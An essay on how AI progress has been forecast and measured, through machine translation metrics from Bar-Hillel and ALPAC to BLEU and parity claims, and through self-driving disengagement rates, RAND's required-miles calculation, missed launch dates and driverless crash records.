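Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early machine translation researcher, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

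Other researchers expected programs to choose between meanings by looking at the surrounding words. A 1954 newspaper report predicted that a machine would eventually translate a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron. In that sentence, "plane" is a good clue to the meaning of "apron". In Bar-Hillel's example, the reader also needs to know the relative sizes of the objects. His colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, but he replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and the ability to draw endless inferences from it.

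Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the number of possible translations a program had eliminated. A 20-word Russian sentence might start with a few tens of thousands of combinations of word meanings. If 16 words were settled and four still had three possible meanings each, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations would remain. Bar-Hillel called it a case of the "80% fallacy" to count this as more than 99 per cent of the work, because the last part would take many times the effort of the rest.

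A logarithmic scale supports his point. If the sentence began with 30,000 combinations, a program would have to halve the number about 15 times to reach one. Reaching 81 takes only about 8.5 halvings, so more than two-fifths of them remain. Even this measure is accurate only if each halving is equally difficult, which Bar-Hillel denied.

Bar-Hillel (1962) made a stronger forecast, writing that, in the view of a growing minority, fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Large language models can now handle the playpen sentence, although it is famous and they have probably seen discussions of it. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but the models learned much of that knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone compiling the encyclopedia he thought they would need.

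### The ALPAC report

In October 1963, three US government agencies that funded translation research asked for an independent review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its findings in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. It concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

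The committee had some measurements with a human baseline. In a 1965 study, readers answered questions about Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw machine output, and machine output corrected by an editor. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, gives the results for both machine versions relative to the human translation.

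| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee had results from this test for only one year. Repeating it every few years would have produced a trend that a forecaster could extrapolate. To assess change over time, the committee compared translations made since November 1964 with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and pointed out that the older ones were easier to read.

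Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison between the 1954 program and later ones a major flaw. The 1954 program translated a few sentences chosen to suit it. The later ones were given general text for which nobody had prepared their dictionaries, so the difficulty of the test had changed far more than the quality of the programs.

The committee's case also depended on cost. In 1962, Georgetown had edited its machine output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. When 22 translators tried editing machine output for another study, eight found it harder than translating, six about the same and eight easier. The committee also doubted that the government needed more translation, since it found more translators than work for them.

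Georgetown researchers remained optimistic. In an interview for Nelson (1967), R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the university's project, predicted "freely usable machine translation" within four to five years. He did not define "usable", and some scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were already satisfied with unedited translations because they arrived quickly. If the phrase means rough translation that anyone can use, a reasonable date is 1997, about 25 years later than Macdonald predicted, when the search company AltaVista put its free Babel Fish service online.

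ALPAC's forecast was more accurate, but it also affected the outcome. Hutchins reports that the committee's findings ended substantial US government funding for about twenty years. Some projects continued, and others had already closed, so the report was not the only cause of the slowdown. Still, the funding cuts make it hard to tell from the slow progress after 1966 whether the committee had judged the technology correctly.

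### How BLEU scores a translation

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with one or more human reference translations. A sequence of n words is called an n-gram. For each length from one to four words, the program calculates a precision:

pₙ = n-grams that match a reference / all n-grams in the machine translation

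It limits, or clips, the number of matches. If the machine repeats "the" seven times and the reference contains it twice, only two count. The program then multiplies the average precision by a brevity penalty, BP, because a system could otherwise get high precision by translating only the easy words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the machine translation is at least as long as the reference. If it is shorter, BP = e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the machine translation and r the length of the reference.

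Suppose the reference is "the committee met in the old library on Monday" and the machine produces "the committee met in the library the Monday". The machine's translation contains "the" three times, but only two can count because the reference contains it twice.

| Length of sequence | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 4 of 7 | 0.571 |
| 3 words | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
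| 4 words | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

The four precisions multiply to 0.1, whose fourth root is 0.562. The machine translation has eight words and the reference nine, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.882. The BLEU score is 0.882 × 0.562 = 0.496, which researchers usually write as 49.6.

Another system might produce "on Monday the members gathered in the old library". This is better English and keeps the word "old", but it shares fewer word sequences with the reference. Its precisions are 7/9, 4/8, 2/7 and 1/6, and its score is only 36.9. Researchers reduce this problem by adding up the matches over a whole test set, which partly averages out chance differences in wording.

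### Why BLEU scores are hard to compare

A BLEU score depends on how many reference translations the test provides, because each extra reference adds sequences that the system's output can match. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the same English–Finnish translations at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

Languages also differ in how they divide meaning into words. Finnish and Latvian use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so a single wrong ending can prevent a match. In Post's tests, one online system scored 17.9 from English into Latvian and 32.0 into Russian, but this does not show that its Russian was nearly twice as good.

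Researchers can get different scores for the same translations of the same test set if they treat punctuation, compound words or capital letters differently. Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of splitting text into words, and often could not tell which one a well-known paper had used. He recommended that everyone let the same scoring program split the text.

A forecaster also needs a human baseline, and BLEU does not provide a useful one. Papineni and colleagues reported that a human translator scored 34.7 against four reference translations and 25.7 against two. These scores are low because skilled translators translate the same sentence in different words. A forecaster who took 34.7 as the human level would have concluded that machines had overtaken people by 2005, when Google's Arabic–English system scored 51.3 against four references.

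### Scores before neural translation

That Arabic score came from the machine translation evaluations that NIST, which also ran the speech tests, held in the 2000s. Google had the best results in 2005, scoring 51.3 for translation from Arabic and 35.3 from Chinese. The best scores fell to 42.8 and 33.9 in 2006 because NIST had added newsgroup posts and broadcast transcripts to the news-agency text used in 2005. As in speech recognition, combining the two years' scores into one record would have shown a decline even though the systems had not become worse.

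Comparing the same teams across years is more informative. Grace reproduced a NIST chart of teams that entered both the 2008 and 2009 evaluations. Most scored better in 2009, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

In 2012 Ernest Davis wrote that for most tasks in vision and language the best software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities" and then improves extremely slowly, though he allowed for important exceptions.

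Davis explained the pattern in an email that Grace reproduces. A trivial method, such as always choosing a word's most common meaning, often works fairly well. Researchers then make a notable improvement with moderate effort and a smaller one with a lot of data and careful tuning. After that, returns keep shrinking. Davis recalled a translation researcher whose system had a BLEU score of about 37 when the competition had 35. The lead did not impress him, but a colleague who specialised in language told him that two points were really hard to gain.

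Davis also compared a 1979 program that extracted facts from news stories with systems built 35 years later. Accuracy had risen from about 40 per cent to about 65 per cent, though he cautioned that the figures came from different tests. His evidence was mostly an impression from the field, and he said he did not keep track of the numbers. That impression reasonably described what tuning the existing methods had achieved, but, as in speech recognition, it did not cover new methods.

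### Neural translation, 2014–2016

The leading systems of 2012 were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in statistics gathered from translated texts, and chose an arrangement that resembled fluent writing. Neural systems use a network that processes the whole source sentence and then produces the translation one word at a time. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google reported a BLEU score of 34.8 for such a system from English to French, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based one. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues soon added attention, which lets the network draw on the source words most relevant to each word it produces.

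The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provided the most widely used record of later progress. Its organisers release new test texts each year, and researchers keep using the older ones for comparison. The table shows well-known results on the 2014 English-to-German test.

| Year | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Phrase-based, University of Edinburgh | 20.7 |
| 2015 | Neural, Stanford University | 23.0 |
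| 2016 | Neural, Google | 26.3 |
| 2017 | Transformer, Google | 28.4 |

This is a gain of 7.7 points in three years, or 2.6 a year, more than the two points that Davis's colleague considered difficult. Post's objections apply to these results too. The test has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and Post could not determine exactly how several of the best-known papers had computed their scores. In his experiments, the choice of word-splitting method changed an English–German score by 0.8 points. Differences of this kind could distort a single year's gain but could hardly explain the total.

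Human judgements also improved. In 2016 Google asked people to rate translations of individual sentences from 0 to 6 and compared its neural system with its phrase-based one and with human translations. It measured the result as:

share of gap closed = (neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

From English to Spanish, the average rating rose from 4.9 to 5.4, closing 87 per cent of the gap with human translations, which averaged 5.5. From Chinese to English, it rose from 3.7 to 4.3, closing 60 per cent of the gap with the human average of 4.6. The test sentences were mostly well-formed ones from Wikipedia and news sites, and the raters saw them out of context. Even so, the plateau Davis described had ended in translation about four years after he described it.

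### Microsoft's parity claim

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, less than two years after its first parity claim in speech recognition. Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft defined parity as reached when the scores people give to machine and human translations do not differ by a statistically significant amount.

Microsoft researchers used the 2017 WMT test and commissioned new translations from professionals, because they thought the original references were not good enough. Bilingual crowd workers saw one translated sentence at a time alongside its Chinese source and rated it from 0 to 100. Their best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. The system also scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

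A weakness of the definition is that a smaller study is more likely to find parity, because it is less likely to detect a significant difference. Microsoft collected enough ratings that this was probably not the main problem. The critics objected mostly to who the raters were, what they saw and where the Chinese sentences came from.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with the human translations. Some judged single sentences and others judged whole documents. The table shows which version they preferred for adequacy (how well it conveyed the original) and for fluency.

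| Judged on | Unit shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the translators judged adequacy, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole documents. A system that handles each sentence separately can translate the same name in two ways or get a pronoun's referent wrong, and readers can notice these errors only when they see the sentences together. The fluency results suggest that the choice of raters also mattered, since the professionals preferred the human translation even on single sentences.

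Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018) examined the test's Chinese source sentences, about half of which were themselves translations from English. Translators tend to write simpler and more standard sentences than authors do, so their sentences are easier to translate, especially back into English. When Toral and colleagues considered only sentences first written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine translations.

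Both replies used fairly small samples, but their findings agree, and each identifies a specific reason for the original result. Microsoft's result still shows that crowd workers could not distinguish its system's translations from those of professionals on single news sentences. A forecast of that result would have been surprising in 2012. The result does not show that the system could translate a whole article as well as a professional.

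Later studies gave similarly mixed results. Martin Popel and colleagues (2020) tested a system on English news translated into Czech and gave the raters context. The system preserved meaning better than a professional agency, but the raters found the human translations more fluent. Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021) gave professional translators the full documents and asked them to mark individual errors in translations by the best WMT systems of 2020. The translators clearly preferred the human translations, while crowd workers had ranked the same systems quite differently. A forecaster could therefore record success or failure for the same systems, depending on the raters.

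### Extrapolating editing time

The Italian company Translated measures machine translation quality without reference translations. Its software records how many seconds per word its translators spend correcting machine suggestions. In 2022 its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented data from more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators. The average time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Translators take about 1 second a word to correct another professional's translation, and the company used this as the human baseline. It said the decline was close to linear and that the average would reach the baseline by the end of the decade, or sooner.

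The rounded figures give a fall of (3.5 − 2) / 7 = 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, closing the remaining one-second gap to the human baseline takes 4.7 years, until about 2027. An exponential curve through the same two points falls by 7.7 per cent a year and reaches the baseline in about 2031. Both estimates are consistent with the company's date.

A third curve, at least as plausible, extrapolates only the editing time above 1 second a word, because much of that second is probably reading time, which no translation system can remove. The time above 1 second fell from 2.5 seconds to 1. If it keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will halve about every 5.3 years without reaching zero, and editors in 2030 will still need about 1.35 seconds a word. Forecasts from error rates were affected by the same choice of scale, and two rounded figures are not enough data to show which scale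 is right.

Editing time has advantages over BLEU. It has a human baseline, comes from professionals doing paid work, and measures something that customers pay for. The amount of data also makes random error tiny. ALPAC's translators had disagreed about whether editing saved effort, and records of editing time could have resolved the disagreement.

But a large sample does not remove bias. Translators may work faster because they gain experience, use better software or feel pressure to accept suggestions that are only good enough. An editor may also pass quickly over a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, and the time saved would count as an improvement. The average can change too if Translated takes on more work in easy languages or subjects. The company could address some of these problems by publishing separate trends for the same translators, languages and types of text.

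The company also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells translation services and develops the system whose progress it was measuring. Trombetti presented the trend as a sign of approaching "singularity" in AI, and his claim received wide press coverage. The average editing time in one profession is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### Kurzweil's 2029 date and recent results

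Ray Kurzweil gave a similar date much earlier, predicting in a 2011 interview published by the Huffington Post that machines would translate as well as people by 2029. He has long given the same year for a machine to pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that judges cannot distinguish from a person's. As in his chess forecast, he relied on the growth of computing power rather than on past scores. The translation milestone in a 2016 survey of AI researchers was easier, since a machine only had to match a fluent speaker with no training as a translator.

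Neither Kurzweil's date nor Translated's has passed, and whether machines have matched human translators so far depends on the languages. Systems have done best on pairs such as English and German, for which they can learn from huge amounts of translated text. In 2019 WMT's raters scored one English–German system above the human reference, but the 2021 study in which professionals marked errors rated human translations above machine output for the same pair. General-purpose language models have since joined the leading systems, but WMT's organisers subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

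Their 2025 findings are subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The organisers selected harder texts, gave systems whole documents and used professional annotators for about half of the 30 language pairs. These changes address many of the criticisms of the 2018 study. They also make the 2025 scores hard to compare with earlier ones, because a lower score may come from harder texts, as it did when NIST changed its test in 2006.

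The 2025 task also included translation from English into Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Systems have far less text to learn from in these languages, so the trend for German is a poor guide to when Maasai will reach human parity. Progress can still be fast from a low starting point. In 2022 Meta reported that its system for 200 languages scored on average 44 per cent higher in BLEU than earlier systems. But a percentage gain in BLEU does not show how far a language still is from human quality. For example, a 44 per cent rise from a score of 10 reaches only 14.4.

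Kurzweil and Translated did not specify which languages machines had to translate at the human level. If the test is translating short news texts between major European languages, both forecasts could come true on time or early. If it includes whole documents in every language that people translate professionally, the same systems could reach the human level many years after both dates.

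## Self-driving disengagement rates and missed launch dates

Self-driving cars had no shared test like ImageNet, because each company drove its own cars on roads it had chosen. The closest thing to a common record came from California, which required companies to report how far their test cars drove themselves on public roads and how often the technology failed or a driver had to take over. According to Claims Journal (2020), these were the only standardised figures on the technology available to the US public.

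### What counted as a disengagement

The first reports appeared in January 2016 and covered driving from September 2014 to November 2015. Later reports ran from December to November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated mode for one of two reasons. Either the car had detected a failure of its technology, or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The usual summary figure is:

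miles per disengagement = miles driven in automated mode / reported disengagements

In the first period, Google's cars drove 424,331 miles with 341 disengagements, or 1,244 miles per disengagement.

Companies had to decide which takeovers counted, since the DMV did not want them to report "each common or routine disengagement". Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In its report for that year, Waymo (2016) said that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, but it listed only 124 disengagements. Its drivers took over whenever they had any doubt. Engineers then replayed each takeover in a simulator to predict what the car would have done, and used the results to decide which takeovers mattered for safety. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the reported figure also depended on Waymo's simulator and its engineers' judgement.

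Other companies' first reports were hard to compare with Google's. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists 967 disengagements for Mercedes-Benz in 1,337 miles, and none for Tesla, which did not state its mileage. Critics cited in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* thought the definition of a disengagement let companies withhold information.

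Even the California DMV described its disengagement reporting rule inconsistently. In its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* for new regulations, the DMV said the old rule had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which contradicts the clarification Waymo had relied on ten years earlier.

### Waymo and Cruise, 2015–2020

Waymo and Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors bought in 2016, did most of the testing. The table gives their figures from the state's records, as reported by Waymo, The Robot Report, Crowe (2021) in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a study of remote help for driverless taxis.

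| Reporting year | Waymo: miles | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles | Cruise: miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 1,244 | | |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 5,128 | 10,000 | 35 or 54 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 5,596 | 128,000 | 1,214 |
| 2018 | 1,272,000 | 11,154 | 448,000 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 1,454,000 | 13,219 | 831,000 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 29,945 | 770,000 | 28,520 |

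Cruise has two figures for 2016 because published counts differ. Consumer Watchdog gives 284 disengagements in 10,015 miles, while Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* gives a rate equal to one every 54 miles. Consumer Watchdog's higher count probably includes Cruise's first months of testing in 2015. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Cruise had over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 and fewer than 3 in September 2016.

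A human driver with Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate would not seem safe, though the figure sounds impressive. The average American drives 13,476 miles a year, so at that rate a passenger would have to grab the wheel every ten months.

The later figures also rest on very few events. Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, so chance alone could easily have put its rate anywhere between about 25,000 and 38,000 miles per disengagement. Its narrow lead over Cruise that year is too small to be meaningful.

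### Extending the trend to human crash rates

WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* extrapolated from only two reports, between which Waymo's rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Three more years of fourfold annual improvement would have meant one disengagement about every 330,000 miles in 2019, but the actual figure was one every 13,219 miles.

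Waymo's own report gave reason to doubt this forecast. Failures that the car detected had fallen by 89 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, but drivers' takeovers for safety reasons had fallen by only 19 per cent, from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo (2017) said in a blog post that the whole decline was safety-related.

The choice between these two series greatly changed the forecast date. Human drivers in the United States have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. If the disengagement rate kept falling by a factor of four each year, it would match that crash rate in 2019. If only drivers' takeovers were counted, and their rate fell 19 per cent each year, the date would be about 2036.

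By 2020 there were six results for Waymo. An exponential curve fitted to them doubles about every 15 months:

miles per disengagement = 29,500 × 1.74^(years after 2020)

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the rates of several kinds of event for human drivers. The table extends the curve to estimate when Waymo's disengagements would become as rare as each of these events. The last column uses only the change from 2016 to 2020, which leaves out the large first-year gain.

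| Human benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Miles between events | Date, 2015–2020 trend | Date, 2016–2020 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, with an estimate of unreported ones | 382 | 262,000 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 526,000 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 1.3 million | 2027 | 2028 |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 92 million | 2034 | 2038 |

Using the human rate for deaths instead of crashes delays the projected date by 9 to 12 years, with the same car and curve. The choice of scale matters even more. Waymo gained an average of 5,740 miles per disengagement each year, and a straight line with that slope would not reach the human rate for reported crashes until about 2107.

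*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compared the best company's disengagement rate with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for US drivers. The best rate fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. If it kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would reach 4.7 in about 2028. The paper suggested that regulators might soon be able to set a limit based on the human crash rate, but cautioned that the state collected only basic information about each disengagement.

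Each of these dates assumes that every disengagement prevented the event it is compared with, whether a crash, an injury or a death. That assumption is far too strict for deaths and probably for crashes, since many disengagements prevent nothing. If one disengagement in ten would have led to a crash, the date for reported crashes moves from 2025 to 2021.

Nobody had a reliable figure for the share of disengagements that would have led to a crash without a test driver. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Using that ratio would put Waymo at the human level in 2016. But those accidents happened with test drivers there to prevent them, so the ratio is weak evidence about a car without a driver. Cruise's ratio in 2017 was also very different, with 22 crashes and 105 disengagements, or about one crash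 for every five disengagements.

### Why miles per disengagement misled

Companies tested on roads of very different difficulty. In 2016 Waymo drove mostly on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, while Cruise chose San Francisco because its crowded streets would expose problems faster. A company could improve its disengagement rate by moving to easier roads, and Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* argues that the measure rewarded this. A company's rate could also worsen when it expanded its test area, since unfamiliar roads can create new problems, as Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) note in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*.

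Even one company's disengagement trend is difficult to interpret, because the difficulty of its tests can change. Waymo's miles per disengagement in California rose by only 9 per cent in 2017, but that year it also shifted much of its testing to Phoenix. The small rise could reflect slower progress or harder tests in California. Consumer Watchdog reported that Nuro, another developer, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its cars may have become worse, or the company may have tested them in harder conditions.

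Safety drivers also differed in caution, and in the same car, a driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble records more disengagements than one who waits. Waymo told its drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary and wrote that it was not trying to minimise disengagements during testing. Some carmakers hardly had a general testing programme. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar quoted by IEEE Spectrum, thought their engineers were occasionally using a car to collect data for a specific project, which would explain their short distances and high rates.

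Disengagement rates counted every disengagement equally, whether it followed a broken wire or prevented a collision, and left out crashes in which the car stayed in automated mode. In Sinha and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of crashes were rear-end collisions, and the self-driving car was at fault in 12 per cent of crashes. A count of disengagements would not identify a car that drove legally but braked in ways other drivers did not expect.

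A trend in how often failures happen can be a very poor guide to their severity, as in Cruise's case. Its miles per disengagement grew almost threefold a year from 2017 to 2020. If that trend had continued, its disengagements would have become as rare as human drivers' reported crashes in early 2023. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits.

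Rare problems like this make it harder to keep improving at the same pace. Suppose common faults cause a disengagement every 2,000 miles and rare situations cause one every 50,000. The overall figure is 1 / (1/2,000 + 1/50,000), or about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If engineers fix every common fault, the figure rises to 50,000, a 26-fold gain. Further gains must then come from handling the rare situations, but a fleet that drives 600,000 miles a year will meet only about 12 of them in that time, and each may need a different solution.

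*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted real collisions and takeovers that, according to a simulation, would have ended in contact. In 6.1 million miles, mostly with a driver present, there were 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, or about one every 130,000 miles, and many were very minor. Counting contacts measures risk more directly than counting all takeovers, but outsiders could not check the simulator.

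### RAND's calculation of the miles needed

A company could also count only actual crashes, injuries and deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive before such a count could show that they were as safe as human drivers.

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than r, the company must drive so far that a car with that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

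e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail no more often than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

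These figures are minimums, because they assume that the event never happens during the test. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The six Waymo reports in the table cover 4.8 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety from test driving alone before they put cars on sale. Their calculation also assumes that the car and driving conditions stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Companies updated their software often, and the requirement becomes even harder to meet if miles driven by old versions do not count. Those miles are still useful evidence if the company can show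 that every new version is at least as safe as the last.

People tend to underestimate these distances when they judge from experience. In a January 2026 article in *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla*, self-driving car specialist Brad Templeton writes that people see 200 perfect drives in a row and conclude that a car is almost ready. He estimates that human drivers have one minor crash about every 150,000 miles. If each drive is 10 miles, 200 drives cover just over 1 per cent of that distance.

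### Announced launch dates

Most of the best-known launch dates for self-driving cars were targets that companies announced to investors, customers or their own engineers. None came from these calculations, and several were announced before California had published its first disengagement report.

| Announced by | Year | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
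| Nissan | 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None on sale by 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | Most people still needed one when he turned 16 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | A small taxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |
| Ford | 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Argo AI, its self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
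| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides in 2021 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018 | Ride-hailing service in Phoenix that year | Started in December 2018, with safety drivers |
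| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Scoring some of these dates as forecasts is a little unfair, because a manager can set an ambitious target without expecting to meet it. *Dude, where's my self-driving car?*, a later forum discussion, describes Urmson's remark as a goal, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* says Google "aims" to release its cars by 2020. But companies announced these dates in public, and many listeners treated them as predictions.

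Despite their faults, California's disengagement figures could have helped forecasters check launch dates. When General Motors announced its 2019 target, Cruise was driving 1,214 miles per disengagement. If every disengagement counted as a crash, Cruise needed a 430-fold improvement in two years to match the human rate for reported crashes. Even if only one disengagement in ten would have become a crash, it needed a 43-fold improvement, and it achieved tenfold. If every disengagement counted as a crash, Google needed about a 420-fold improvement between early 2016 and 2020, and it achieved 24-fold.

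The Robot Report described Waymo's 2018 launch target just months before it was due, and the company met it in a limited form. The short horizon helped, as it did in Brundage's Atari forecasts. The loose definition of "self-driving" also helped, because a taxi service could open under that label with a driver still at the wheel.

### Driverless services and their crash record

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some cities. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run smaller services in the United States.

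These services still account for a tiny share of driving. Stewart (2025) estimates in *Autonomous vehicle timeline* that Waymo's cars drove about 27 million miles in 2024, while all US drivers covered 3.2 trillion. Assuming that Waymo accounted for a quarter of autonomous driving, he calculates that about one US mile in 30,000 was autonomous. If that share doubled every year, autonomous cars would drive half of all miles by about 2038. He chose annual doubling as an example, and such rapid growth may not last 14 years.

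With so many miles, researchers can compare crashes directly instead of using disengagements. The largest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, was published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. Because such crashes are rare, the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 39 to 99 per cent. The cars also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

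Waymo employees wrote the study, and estimating the human crash rate involves many choices, such as how to account for crashes not reported to the police. But companies must report their crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the self-driving crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), for example, combined federal crash reports with mileage from a California regulator to study Waymo and Cruise. A raw crash count is of little use without mileage. California had received 915 collision reports by January 2026, according to California DMV (2026), and companies must file one for any property damage.

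Some people consider the evidence strong enough to act on. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who compares it to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The comparison is imperfect because nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, and the results come from one company in places it selected. They do not apply to other companies' cars or to snowy roads that Waymo has not yet served.

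RAND's point still holds for deaths. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and a fleet just as dangerous would have no deaths about a quarter of the time. Waymo's cars have been involved in a few fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo waiting at a traffic light. Researchers have good evidence about injuries, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for them to measure the death rate with any precision.

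### California's replacement for the disengagement report

California has dropped the disengagement report. The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), cautioned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also excluded cars operating under a deployment permit, which companies need for a commercial service. As Waymo moved from testing to paid rides, the reports stopped covering its most mature operations. A forecaster who continued the series past 2020 would have tracked an increasingly unrepresentative set of cars.

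The new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. In its reasons for them, the DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Depending on their permits, companies now report:

- malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and make a person take over
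- driverless cars that become immobilised
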